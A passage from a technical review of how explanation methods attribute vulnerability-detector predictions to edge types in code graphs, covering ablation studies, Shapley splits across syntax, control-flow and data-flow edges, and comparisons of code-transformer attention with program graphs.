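On ReVeal, this is the best-supported explanation. Eleven of the twelve explainers did worse than random scores, so their histograms are poor evidence of what the model used. CAM, the only one that did better, was not among the two explainers that gave more relevance to meaningful edges in vulnerable functions.

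Low sparsity may explain what went wrong. Seven of the nine general methods had almost identical results on ReVeal, with 0.10 for descriptive accuracy, 0.71 for robustness, 0.00 for contrastivity and 0.14 or 0.15 for sparsity. A sparsity this low means that nearly every node scored close to the maximum. Tiny differences in score, or the way ties were broken, would then decide which nodes made the top 10 per cent.

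To measure robustness, Ganz and colleagues deleted edges with probabilities from 0.5 to 75 per cent and calculated the area under the resulting curve, so a ranking that never changed would score about 0.75. Random relevance scores got 0.07. The seven methods got 0.71 on ReVeal, which means they marked nearly the same nodes however many edges were missing. Either ReVeal hardly used its edges or these methods couldn't detect that it did. In both cases, a histogram showing mostly syntax edges is not evidence that ReVeal relied more on syntax than on data flow.

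Misplaced relevance is a weaker explanation for BGNN4VD. SmoothGrad clearly beat random scores there, and removing fewer than 10 per cent of the nodes brought the model close to guessing, so SmoothGrad had found nodes that mattered. The step from those nodes to edge types is more likely to be the weak point.

### Does syntax carry useful information?

Some bugs are visible mainly in syntax, such as the faulty condition behind CVE-2020-8597. If a detector caught such a bug from the structure of the condition, a syntax-heavy explanation would be correct. Ganz and colleagues, however, assume that syntax edges contain little information about vulnerabilities, so they don't treat reliance on syntax as a success.

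The root-node check provides little evidence about this possibility because removing a root deletes only the syntax edges at the top of the tree, not those inside conditions and calls. Removing all syntax edges is a more direct test. *DSHGT* (2023) presents another vulnerability detector that uses code property graphs. Its performance fell markedly without syntax edges, and also without control-flow or control-dependence edges. Syntax edges were therefore useful to that detector, although they may have helped mainly by connecting nodes that would otherwise be far apart.

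For BGNN4VD, SmoothGrad's histogram can't distinguish this explanation from the artefact explanation, because a model that recognises faulty conditions and one that recognises a project's coding style could both have attributions mostly on syntax edges.

### Later breakdowns by edge type

Few later studies report edge-type totals, and none seems to have repeated the comparison across these three detectors. Ganz reprints the 2021 paper in his thesis, but his summary adds no new edge-type results and covers only the criteria scores for Devign and ReVeal. He calls those scores misleading because the group's later fuzzing study, *Hunting for Truth* (Ganz, Rall and colleagues, 2023), ranked the explainers differently.

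Other work has looked at statements instead of edges. Chu and colleagues compare explainers by whether they find the code changed in a repair, and *Coca* (2024) treats an explanation as a set of statements. Statements are easier for a developer to use, but a list of them doesn't show which relation between them the model relied on.

Haque and colleagues do give edge types for their detector, ExplainVulD, but only for the top five edges of one Chrome function. They conclude from this example that the model doesn't rely on spurious correlations. One function is too little evidence for that, and the top five nodes suggest the opposite. Four of them are the function's name, its return type and two parameter types. The name ranked second, and Chakraborty and colleagues found earlier detectors using irrelevant features, including names.

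Edge-type totals need checking against the model's accuracy, as a result from outside vulnerability detection shows. *Algorithm Selection for Software Verification using Graph Neural Networks* (2022) presents Graves, a network that predicts which verification tool will work best on a C program. When the researchers trained networks on different sets of edge types, syntax edges had a negligible effect on accuracy, while control-flow and data-flow edges each had a significant effect. An explainer that put most of its weight on syntax edges in Graves would be highlighting the edge type that affected accuracy least.

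## Removing edge types or separating them inside the model

Retraining a network on different sets of edge types, as in the Graves study, shows whether an edge type carries useful information that the other inputs lack. To find out whether a particular trained network depends on an edge type, an analyst has to delete those edges from its input without retraining it.

### Retraining and deletion

Suppose a detector has an F1 score of 90. Deleting the data-flow edges from its input lowers the score to 60, but a new detector trained without those edges reaches 89. The first detector used data flow, but the task didn't require it, since the second could get nearly the same information from syntax and control flow. An explainer that attributed a large share of the first detector's predictions to data flow would be right, even though the retraining result seems to contradict it.

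The same split appears in ordinary statistics. In a simulation in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), measures that retrain the model gave two features less importance as they became more correlated, while measures that shuffle a feature's values and rerun the original model did not. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) reports that methods without retraining give positive importance to every feature the model uses, even unnecessary ones. This is a drawback when studying the task but desirable when explaining the model.

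Deletion has its own weakness, because the network was not trained on graphs with those edges missing. Jiang, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Is Meta-Path Attention an Explanation?*, pruned graphs of film data and found that one network's score dropped clearly. When the network was retrained on the pruned graphs, its score largely recovered and sometimes passed the original, so much of the drop came from the unfamiliar input. But retraining can't simply replace deletion, since, as *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) acknowledges, the retrained model is no longer the model being explained.

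Both procedures remove connections along with their types. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) avoids this in graphs of reasoning steps by keeping every edge and giving one type at a time a neutral label. In a program graph, relabeling data-flow edges this way would preserve the shortcuts they provide and remove only the information about their type.

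### Seven graphs of the same programs

Kadoshnikov and colleagues ran the most complete retraining experiment. They used Juliet, a collection of small C and C++ test programs with deliberately planted bugs, from the US standards institute NIST. They compiled the programs and used Binary Ninja, a reverse-engineering tool, to turn the machine code back into a more readable form. The graphs of each program had the same nodes and differed only in their edges. A four-layer relational network, which has a separate weight matrix for each edge type, sorted the programs into 18 kinds of bug and a "not vulnerable" class. They trained the network 50 times on each combination of edge types, with a new random split of the data each time.

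| Edges | Weighted F1 | Plain average over classes |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Control flow | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Data dependence | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Syntax and data dependence | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Control flow and data dependence | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Syntax and control flow | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| All three | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The weighted score counts large classes more heavily. By either measure, syntax and control flow together do much better than either alone, probably in part because control-flow edges record statement order and these syntax edges don't. Control flow is also split into five edge types, such as "true branch" and "false branch", so it gets five weight matrices, while syntax and data dependence get one each.

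Adding data dependence to the other two raised the weighted score by only 0.01, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.9994). This is not strong evidence of no effect, because only a gap of about 0.1 would have counted as significant. The test's degrees of freedom correspond to 147 numbers, the seven graphs' average scores in 21 rows of a results table, rather than to the 350 training runs. Two of the 21 rows are themselves averages of the other 19.

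The results for individual classes suggest a small gain from data dependence. It raised the F1 score in 12 classes, lowered it in three and left four unchanged. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance alone about 3.5 per cent of the time. This figure is rough because the same networks produced the scores for all the classes.

### Why data dependence alone does badly

The 0.20 for data dependence largely reflects how the graph is built. Each data-dependence edge runs from the variable node at a definition to the variable node where the program reads the value. In a graph of `f` built this way, an edge would connect the parameter `n` to the `n` inside the call. The call is a separate node, and only a syntax edge would connect it to its arguments. Without syntax edges, the call, the comparison and the literal `8` would all be isolated.

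Kadoshnikov and colleagues also removed identifiers, so all variable nodes look alike. The network can learn something about the pattern of definitions and reads, but it can't learn from the edges whether a value ends up in a bounds check or a memory copy. It almost never recognised safe programs, with an F1 score of 0.08, compared with 0.55 for improper input validation.

Combining data dependence with control flow still leaves statements unconnected to their variables, because control-flow edges only join statements to each other. Even so, the combination raised the score for arithmetic errors (here, division by zero) from 0.28 to 0.82, though the weighted average rose by only 0.03.

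### What synthetic programs hide

With identifiers removed, only data-dependence edges show which variable nodes stand for the same variable. Without these edges, the version of `f` that checks `n` and the faulty version that checks `m` have identical graphs, so a network can't tell the correct check from the one on the wrong variable. A network without these edges still scored 0.94 on Juliet.

This strongly suggests that the networks could succeed by recognising templates. Kadoshnikov and colleagues note that Juliet contains many near-duplicates, which an automatic generator produced with small variations in control flow, and that its safe programs often repeat the same corrected statements. Random splits are likely to put near-copies of one program in both the training and the test data. The graphs also have no edges between functions, so they don't show when a value passes from one function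 to another. In real software, where a bug can consist entirely of checking the wrong variable, data dependence may add much more than 0.01.

Other retraining experiments rank the edge types differently. Luo and colleagues' study of heterogeneous networks measured an accuracy on source code of about 90 per cent for control flow, 87 for the program dependence graph and 84 for syntax. In *Modeling Code* (2025), a network used a compiler's internal form of each program to predict whether the program would run faster on a CPU or a GPU. Type and data-flow edges mattered most there, and removing control flow lowered the score by only four percentage points. In *Typilus* (2020), which predicts variable types, removing syntactic edges lowered accuracy, while data-flow edges had a negligible effect. An edge type's usefulness depends on the task, the data and the rest of the graph.

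### Shapley values over edge types

Shapley values can divide the final score among the three edge types by averaging each type's contribution over every order of adding the types. This is the only rule that satisfies four fairness conditions, one of which is that the parts add up to the total (*GraphSVX*, 2021). *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) applies the rule to the predictive performance of groups of features, and an edge type can be treated as such a group.

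Let $v(S)$ be the weighted F1 score of a network trained with the edge types in $S$, and write $A$ for syntax, $C$ for control flow and $D$ for data dependence. The value of data dependence is

$$\phi_D = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[v(D)-v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{6}\big[v(AD)-v(A)\big] + \tfrac{1}{6}\big[v(CD)-v(C)\big] + \tfrac{1}{3}\big[v(ACD)-v(AC)\big]$$

The fractions follow from the six possible orders, in which data dependence comes first, second and last twice each. The seven published scores include every value needed except $v(\varnothing)$, the score without any edges.

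| Edge type | Joins first | Joins second | Joins last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | $0.75 - v(\varnothing)$ | 0.23 or 0.59 | 0.21 | $0.457 - v(\varnothing)/3$ |
| Control flow | $0.71 - v(\varnothing)$ | 0.19 or 0.54 | 0.16 | $0.412 - v(\varnothing)/3$ |
| Data dependence | $0.20 - v(\varnothing)$ | 0.04 or 0.03 | 0.01 | $0.082 - v(\varnothing)/3$ |

The missing score, for a network without edges, matters most for data dependence. If that score were 0.20, the three values would be 0.390, 0.345 and, for data dependence, 0.015. If it were above about 0.245, the value for data dependence would be negative.

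A score that high is quite possible, because the nodes alone can contain a lot of information. In *GraphPass*, Saglain (2026) trained networks on artificial control-flow graphs to choose among five sequences of compiler optimisations. A graph convolutional network reached 92.2 per cent accuracy with the true edges, 86.5 with random edges and 95.0 with none. An attention-based network did worst without edges, reaching 93.1, 89.5 and 87.0 per cent in the same three conditions. The nodes carried some information about the edges, such as how many successors each block had. Kadoshnikov and colleagues' nodes carry less, so only an experiment can determine their missing score.

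### Why redundancy makes the split debatable

Even with the missing score, the split would be debatable. Suppose two edge types carry exactly the same information, and a network scores 0.90 with either or both of them and 0.30 with neither. Removing one type doesn't change the score, so by that measure both are worthless, while the Shapley value gives each of them 0.30. But the Shapley values would be the same whether a trained network used only the first type or only the second.

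Statisticians disagree about whether this even split is desirable. *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks* (2022) counts it as an advantage that Shapley values can be positive for redundant variables, when leaving out one variable at a time assigns zero to each of them. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) argues that it should be impossible to estimate the importance of one variable in a perfectly correlated set, so a method that returns a definite number hides the problem. *Feature Importance* (2023) finds that correlation compromises both approaches.

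Edge types overlap in practice too. *Program Classification Using Gated Graph Attention Neural Network for Online Programming Service* (2019) tested a classifier with seven edge types and found that removing any one of them rarely changed accuracy much. In the Juliet experiment, removing syntax from the full graph lowers the score by 0.21, removing control flow by 0.16 and removing data dependence by 0.01. These drops add up to 0.38. The rest of the 0.95, apart from what the nodes achieve alone, comes from combinations of edge types.

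Analysts can also dispute the choice of orders. A tool needs the syntax tree and the control flow to compute data dependence, so an analyst might allow only the two orders in which data dependence comes last. The value of data dependence then falls from 0.082 minus a third of the missing score to exactly 0.01. Syntax gets 0.49 and control flow 0.45, each minus half of the missing score. The 0.01 figure is the relevant one for a team that already has the other two graphs and is deciding whether to add data dependence. None of these splits describes what a single trained network uses, because each compares networks trained separately on different sets of edges.

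### A separate pipeline for each graph

Some detectors keep the edge types apart by design. Zhuang, Suneja and colleagues (2021), in *Software Vulnerability Detection via Deep Learning over Disaggregated Code Graph Representation*, present 3GNN, which sends the syntax tree, the control-flow graph and the data-flow graph through three pipelines. In each layer, nodes exchange messages within one graph, and a pooling step then discards half of them. Each pipeline ends with a single vector, and only the last step combines the three:

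$$\hat{y} = \sigma\big(\mathrm{MLP}([g_{AST}, g_{DFG}, g_{CFG}])\big)$$

On Draper, a dataset of more than a million functions labeled with the help of static-analysis tools, 3GNN had an F1 score of 54.32, compared with 50.80 for a gated network on the merged graph. Pooling may explain some of the gap, since the gated network lacked it. On the smaller dataset from QEMU and FFmpeg, 3GNN beat the best rival, a network that takes plain text as input, by only 0.12 points.

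Zhuang and colleagues also tried each graph alone. F1 fell by 37 per cent with only control flow and by 14 per cent with only data flow, while syntax alone came within 3.5 per cent of the full model. Data flow did better than control flow, the reverse of the Juliet result. Data flow probably did so much better here partly because each node contains its own source text, so the data-flow pipeline can find `memcpy` in a node without a syntax edge.

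The text in the nodes also limits what the separation can show. If the final step were a single linear layer, the score before $\sigma$ would be an exact sum of three terms, one per graph, plus a constant. Even then, a large data-flow term might come from the words in the nodes and reveal little about the edges. The actual final step has several layers, so the contributions also interact, and the pipelines share their weights. Zhuang and colleagues left explanations of 3GNN to future work.

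### Edge types in gated networks

A network can also process all the edges together and attach a type to each message. The detector in *Enhancing Code Vulnerability Detection via Vulnerability-Preserving Data Augmentation*, FGVulDet, learns a vector $e$ for each edge type and joins it to the sender's vector before multiplying both by a shared matrix. Splitting the matrix into two parts shows what the type does:

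$$a_v = \sum_u \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_1 h_u + W_2\, e_{uv}\big)$$

The second term is the same for all edges of the same type, so each type shifts the message by a fixed amount before ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The two edges from the comparison to the call in `f` therefore carry different messages, and an explainer that masks messages can score them separately.

The ablation compares FGVulDet, without its extra training data, with a gated network that ignores edge types. All the edges stay in place.

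| Bug type | F1 without types | F1 with types | Precision without types | Precision with types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory leak | 53.87 | 54.32 | 64.96 | 64.45 |
| Infinite loop | 55.38 | 57.80 | 51.64 | 51.07 |
| Buffer overflow | 57.84 | 62.60 | 55.71 | 56.52 |
| Operation after free | 55.53 | 58.63 | 51.67 | 50.54 |
| Race condition | 54.24 | 60.69 | 53.49 | 52.10 |

F1 rose for all five bug types, but precision rose only for buffer overflows. For the other four, F1 rose mainly because the typed network flagged more functions. About half of the functions in this dataset are vulnerable, so a model that flagged every function would have an F1 of about 67, higher than any in the table. The buffer-overflow result is the best evidence that edge types helped the network distinguish vulnerable code from repaired code, and it fits the view that overflows depend on where values come from.

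### Edge types in ExplainVulD

Haque and colleagues put the edge type into the attention mechanism of their detector, ExplainVulD. Attention gives each incoming message a weight, and the weights at one node add up to 1:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\Big(\mathbf{a}^{\top}\phi\big(W_q h_i \,\|\, W_k h_j \,\|\, W_e e_{ij}\big)\Big), \qquad h'_i = \sigma\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ij} W_v h_j\Big)$$

Here, $e_{ij}$ is the vector for the edge's type, and the double bars denote concatenation. The edge type affects the message's weight but not its content, which is always $W_v h_j$.

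Over 30 runs each, F1 averaged 48.23 with the type vectors and 44.65 without them. The gain appeared only when nodes had both of Haque and colleagues' features, one from the code's words and one from random walks through the graph. With either feature alone, the type vectors changed F1 by about 0.3 points. The random-walk features also record the type of every edge the walks cross, so the version without type vectors still received edge types through its nodes. No edge score can measure that part of the edge types' influence.

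The explanation combines attention and gradients by averaging them, so a node can rank highly on one signal even if the other is zero. A node's score is

$$r_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert \nabla_{x_i}\hat{y}_c \rVert + \alpha_i\big)$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the node's weight in the final pooling step. These weights add up to 1 over the whole graph, so in a graph of 500 nodes they average 0.002. The gradient has no such limit, and whichever signal happens to have the larger scale can decide the ranking.

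Edge scores have a different problem, in the part that measures how sensitive the output is to the type vector. If a node has only one incoming edge, the softmax gives that edge a weight of 1 whatever its type, so the sensitivity is exactly zero, even when the message is essential. In the graph of `f`, this applies to ten of the 13 syntax edges and to none of the others, because most nodes in a syntax tree receive messages only from their parent. Edge scores can therefore understate the importance of syntax for reasons unrelated to what the detector learned, unless the software also adds an edge from each node to itself.

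### Whether separation makes attributions more trustworthy

Separating edge types solves the problem of parallel edges, because an explainer can score each type's own pipeline, matrix or vector, but the scores can still be wrong. Jiang and colleagues tested this on networks that process different kinds of connection in separate channels and learn an attention weight for each channel. They trained each network 100 times on graphs of research papers or films and checked whether a channel's gradient-based contribution was higher in runs that gave it a higher weight.

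The two rankings agreed in five of six settings, with correlations from 0.41 to 0.86, but in the sixth the correlation was 0.05, not significantly different from zero. On the film data, one network put nearly all its attention on a single channel, although forcing an equal mixture gave better predictions. The gradient scores may be wrong too, so agreement between the rankings doesn't show that either is faithful to the model. Still, in at least one setting, a reader who took the learned weights as an explanation would have been misled or unable to tell whether the explanation was right.

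The ablations in 3GNN, FGVulDet and ExplainVulD compare separately trained networks, so they show that edge types can improve a detector but don't settle how any one trained detector uses them. That use might be very different from what the average gain suggests.

The detector has to separate edge types too, not just the explainer. *VulEXplaineR*, by Mahdavifar, Saqib and colleagues, extends PGExplainer for assembly code by giving it each edge's type, either a jump within a function or a call to another function, so that it can score the two differently. However, the detector is a graph convolutional network that receives block features and connections but not edge types. If the explainer favours calls, they may connect blocks that matter to the detector, but the detector can't have used the labels to treat calls and jumps differently.

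## Attention in code transformers compared with syntax and data-flow edges

Most code transformers read a program as a sequence of tokens, so they have no edge types to delete or separate. Their attention weights do link tokens to each other, and researchers have compared these links with the program's syntax and data-flow edges. A close match shows that the weights resemble a relation, but testing whether a prediction depends on that relation requires changing the weights or the vectors inside the model.

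### Turning attention into edges

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads. A head computes a weight $\alpha_{ij}$ for each pair of tokens and uses the weights to mix information from other tokens into each token's vector:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

The query $q_i$, the key $k_j$ and the value $v_j$ are learned transformations of the tokens' current vectors, and $d$ is the length of a query. Token $i$ "attends to" token $j$ when $\alpha_{ij}$ is large. The weights in each token's row sum to 1. CodeBERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 tables of weights for every program.

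An analyst turns one of these tables into a graph by drawing an edge wherever the weight exceeds a threshold. Precision is the share of these attention edges that match a relation in the program, and recall is the share of the program's relations that have an attention edge. The F-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

The statement `len = n + 1` has five tokens. Tokens are the leaves of the syntax tree, so no syntax edge joins two of them directly. These studies instead call two tokens syntactically related if they have the same parent. Here `len` and `=` are both children of the assignment, and `n`, `+` and `1` are all children of the sum. Counting both directions, that makes eight relations. There is one data-flow relation, from `len` to its source `n`. Suppose a head has these weights:

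| From | to `len` | to `=` | to `n` | to `+` | to `1` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `len` | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| `=` | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| `n` | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| `+` | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| `1` | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Leaving out each token's attention to itself, the two thresholds used in the literature give very different graphs.

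| Threshold | Attention edges | Syntactic precision | Syntactic recall | Data-flow recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 0 of 1 |
| 0.05 | 11 | 7 of 11 (64%) | 7 of 8 (88%) | 1 of 1 |

At 0.3, all four of the head's edges run from a token to the next one. Neighbouring tokens often have the same parent, which makes the head look like a precise but incomplete record of syntax. Precision should also be compared with a base rate, as edge-type shares should. Eight of the 20 possible edges are syntactic, so edges drawn at random would average 40 per cent precision.

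In the statement `len = n`, both variables are children of the assignment, so attention from `len` to `n` matches both a syntactic relation and a data-flow relation. As with parallel edges in a program graph, the attention weight alone can't show which relation the attention head follows.

### GraphCodeBERT

One well-known transformer does receive data-flow edges. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *GraphCodeBERT*, started from CodeBERT and trained it further on 2.3 million functions in six languages. Their model's input consists of a comment, the code, and one extra entry, or node, for each occurrence of a variable. A mask $M$ decides which entries may attend to which:

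$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)$$

$M_{ij}$ is 0 if entry $i$ may attend to entry $j$. Otherwise it is minus infinity, which makes the attention weight exactly zero. A variable node may attend to itself, to its own token in the code, and to the nodes its value comes from. For `len = n + 1`, the `len` node may attend to the `n` node, but the `n` node may not attend to the `len` node. The ordinary tokens `len` and `n` can still attend to each other, so the model can get the same information without the data-flow edge.

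Two of the three training tasks concern these nodes. In one, the model predicts hidden data-flow edges, and in the other it predicts which code token a node belongs to.

Guo and colleagues tested the model on code search, which means finding the function that matches a description. They scored it by mean reciprocal rank, the average across searches of 1 divided by the correct function's rank. The full model scored 0.713, compared with 0.707 without edge prediction, 0.703 without node alignment, and 0.693 without any data flow.

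The last figure may overstate what data flow contributed. The scores without data flow are identical to CodeBERT's in all six languages, which suggests that the ablated model is CodeBERT itself. If so, the 0.02 gap also reflects the additional training. Like other retraining experiments, this ablation doesn't show how much the finished model uses data flow.

Guo and colleagues also measured attention from the special token at the start of the input, whose final vector the model uses for the search. They report both the share of this attention that goes to variable nodes and the share of the input that those nodes make up, so the two right-hand columns below are easy to calculate.

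| Language | Nodes' share of input | Nodes' share of attention | Enrichment | Attention per node, relative to a code token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 5.4% | 10.3% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Ruby | 9.9% | 17.7% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Python | 19.4% | 32.3% | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The table therefore accounts for the number of variable nodes, and each one gets about twice as much attention as a code token. But every node stands for a variable, whereas the code tokens include brackets and commas, which may get little attention in any model. A fairer comparison would set the nodes against the code tokens of the same variables. The table also measures attention to nodes, not along edges, so the preference for nodes might remain even if someone shuffled all the data-flow edges.

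A case study comes closer to testing the model's predictions. It uses a function that computes a sum `a` and a mean `b` and returns `a`, with a comment saying that it returns the sum. Guo and colleagues changed `return a` to `return b`, which altered the data flow but kept the shape of the syntax tree. The model's probability that the comment was correct fell from 0.66 to 0.46, below the cutoff of 0.5. In the version of the model without data flow, the probability barely changed, from 0.87 to 0.86. This is the right kind of evidence, but it is a single example without a renaming control.

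### Syntax in the attention of CodeBERT

Wan, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do They Capture?*, compared the attention of CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT with syntax trees in Python, Java and PHP. They used 5,000 code samples and an attention threshold of 0.3, and left out heads with fewer than 100 weights above it. They measured only precision. The best of up to 144 heads per model reached 67.25 per cent in CodeBERT and 59 per cent in GraphCodeBERT. They concluded that attention aligns strongly with syntax, but these figures don't describe a typical head.

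They also tested the hidden states, the vectors that each layer produces for the tokens. They trained a linear map so that the squared distance between two tokens' mapped vectors would match their distance in the syntax tree. On Python code, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances rose from 0.60 before CodeBERT's first layer to 0.85 after its fifth. GraphCodeBERT reached 0.86, so its training on data flow did not make syntax harder to recover.

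Zhang, Li and Jin (2022), in *What does Transformer learn about source code?*, built graphs from a transformer's attention. For each pair of tokens, they took the highest attention weight from any head in the last layer. They kept the tree of links with the largest total weight and used the head that supplied each link's weight as its edge type. They then added edges between neighbouring tokens and gave the graphs to a separate network for a version of the variable misuse task that also requires locating the wrong variable.

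| Graph | Average edges | Bugs located and repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | 193.3 | 78.18% |
| From GraphCodeBERT's attention | 183.2 | 77.81% |
| From CodeBERT's attention | 185.4 | 77.33% |
| Neighbouring tokens only | 114.9 | 72.12% |

The attention graphs closed 86 to 94 per cent of the gap between the simplest graph and the hand-built one. Many of their edges matched syntactic and data-flow edges in the hand-built graph, but few matched control-flow edges. The experiment lacks a baseline graph with about 70 extra edges chosen some other way, such as the random-walk edges that did about as well as hand-engineered ones in earlier work on variable misuse. It shows that CodeBERT's attention contains links another network can use, but doesn't test whether CodeBERT uses them.

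### What a lower threshold recovers

Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, questioned the usual attention threshold of 0.3. They ran models with 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters on 3,000 Python programs, after removing all comments. In the five models whose distributions they list, the threshold discards all but 0.08 to 0.22 per cent of attention values.

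That figure is less serious than it sounds, because a token's attention weights add up to 1, so at most three of them can exceed 0.3. In a program with 200 tokens, a threshold of 0.3 therefore discards at least 98.5 per cent of the values, whatever the model has learned. Anand and colleagues' own threshold of 0.05, which gave most heads their best F-score, still discards about 98 per cent of CodeBERT's values.

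Their stronger argument is that recall was very low at 0.3. They also found that the heads with the best precision mostly attend to the next token, as in the five-token example. This finding may not apply to Wan and colleagues' results, because a footnote in that paper excludes neighbouring tokens from the syntactic relations. Under that rule, none of the four edges above 0.3 in the example would count as a match. The objection to judging heads by precision alone still applies.

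At an attention threshold of 0.05, attention recovered 30 to 40 per cent of the syntactic relations and about half of the data-flow relations. Anand and colleagues infer that self-attention misses most relations in code. But the figures come from the best single head in each layer, and one head may well cover relations that another misses, so recall for all heads together could be much higher, although precision would probably fall.

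To see which relations were missing, they counted how many edges per token they would have to add or delete to turn a head's graph into each program graph. Matching the data-flow graphs took the fewest changes, perhaps partly because these graphs have few edges. A head with no edges would need one change to match the data flow of `len = n + 1` and eight to match its syntax.

Anand and colleagues' main finding comes from comparing a syntax graph that contains only relations between syntactic tokens, such as keywords, operators and brackets, with one that also includes relations involving identifiers. The second graph needed 1.5 to 2 times as many changes. They conclude that attention doesn't encode the links between syntactic tokens and identifiers. For example, one head linked the keyword `if` to `is` but not to the variable being tested.

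The increase supports a slightly weaker conclusion, that each of these heads misses most of the added relations but not necessarily all of them. Each added relation that a head already has lowers the number of changes by one, and each one it lacks raises it by one, so the total rises whenever the head has fewer than half of them.

### Relations in the hidden states

Anand and colleagues also tested the hidden states with DirectProbe, which groups pairs of token vectors into clusters by label, without training a classifier, and checks whether new pairs fall into the right cluster. In GraphCodeBERT's last layer, the method was right for 94 per cent of the identifier pairs labelled "comes from", 93 per cent of those labelled "computed from" and 71 per cent of those labelled "no edge".

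The lower figure for unrelated pairs means that nearly a third of them were mistaken for data flow. In seven other models, accuracy on unrelated pairs was between 57 and 69 per cent. A variable usually has the same name where it gets its value and where the program uses it, so matching names may account for much of the success on "comes from" pairs.

Syntax was harder to recover. DirectProbe predicted the distance in the tree between a keyword and an identifier, which ranged from two steps to six. This distance distinguishes `if a:`, where `a` is two steps from `if`, from `if a == b:`, where it is three steps away. For GraphCodeBERT, accuracy fell from 79 per cent at two steps to 49 per cent at six. Random guessing among the five distances would be right 20 per cent of the time, so the vectors contain some but not all of this information.

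Larger and fine-tuned models did worse on many of these tests, even though they write better code. Anand and colleagues suggest that such models rely on memorised code and shortcuts, and that the missing links could be a fundamental limitation of transformers. Later evidence counts against such a limitation. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) describes a later language model, CWM, that reliably predicts the execution of Python programs line by line. A model can evidently track variables and branches even if no single head's attention looks like a program graph.

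### Why agreement doesn't show dependence

A large attention weight can have a small effect, because the head multiplies it by the value vector $v_j$. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09 to the head's output, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5 adds one of length 0.5. Later layers can also make no use of what a head has added, or get the same information from another head.

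After the first layer, a token's vector also contains information from other tokens. A head in layer 8 that attends to `n` may be collecting information that the vector at `n` picked up from a comment. Evidence from outside programming also supports caution in interpreting attention. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) found that average attention to a linguistic relation was dissociated from performance, which suggests that the models have redundant ways of doing the same task.

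The direct test is to block a link in the trained model and see whether the output changes. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) treats heads found through their attention as candidates until they pass such a test. Setting a link's score to minus infinity before the softmax makes its weight zero, as GraphCodeBERT's mask does. As controls, the experiment also blocks links from an unrelated word and uses heads chosen at random from the same layers. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) blocks individual heads from attending to chosen positions while every other head and layer runs unchanged.

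The same test could be applied to a vulnerability detector. In the earlier program that sets `n` to an attacker's number, overwrites it with 8 and then copies `n` bytes, an analyst could block attention from the `n` in the copy to the assignment `n = 8`. If the detector then flagged this safe program, but did not flag it when unrelated links were blocked, its prediction would depend on that link. An unchanged prediction would be weaker evidence, because the information could reach the output through another token. The softmax also redistributes the blocked weight to other tokens, so blocking one link always changes others.

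### Following a value through a small transformer

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, traced data flow inside a transformer with 37.8 million parameters, which they trained on synthetic 17-line programs. A shortened example is `b = 8`, `q = b`, `z = q`, followed by a request for the value of `z`. The real programs also contained irrelevant assignments. The trained model answered correctly more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

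To find where the model stored the answer, they changed the 8 to another digit and ran both programs. They then copied one internal vector from the changed run into the original run. If the model then gave the new digit, that vector had carried the value. This technique is called interchange intervention or activation patching.

In many programs, the value moved along the chain of assignments. It appeared on the right-hand side of the first assignment around layer 6 and at later steps around layers 7 to 9, and a few heads moved it from one step to the next. Changing the vectors changed the answer, which is much stronger evidence than a match between attention and edges.

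Early in training, when its accuracy was 56 per cent, the same model often took a shortcut and just gave the number on the first line. The finished model still used this shortcut when the answer was on that line, sending the number straight to the last token in the early layers. One trained model can therefore follow data flow in some programs and bypass it in others, and an average over all programs would hide this.

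### Variables in larger code models

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, tested whether models can use the information that a probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states, finds in those states. For short Python programs with one-digit answers, they recorded the first layer at which a probe could read the correct answer. They then copied the hidden state into a prompt without the code to find the first layer from which the model's own remaining layers could produce the answer. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this layer came on average 10.7 layers after the probe's, a gap of over a third of the model's depth. Across 16 models, the gap ranged from 24 to 42 per cent of the depth. A successful probe, including one for data flow, therefore doesn't show that the model can use the information at that layer.

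They also compared loops with code that performs the same updates in different syntax, written out line by line. The probe could read the answer at about the same layer in both versions, but the model more often failed to make it usable in the written-out one. For programs with two linked variables, they copied the output of late feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, from the loop run into the written-out run. This closed 82.6 per cent of the gap in the correct answer's score, while copying attention output closed 10.9 per cent.

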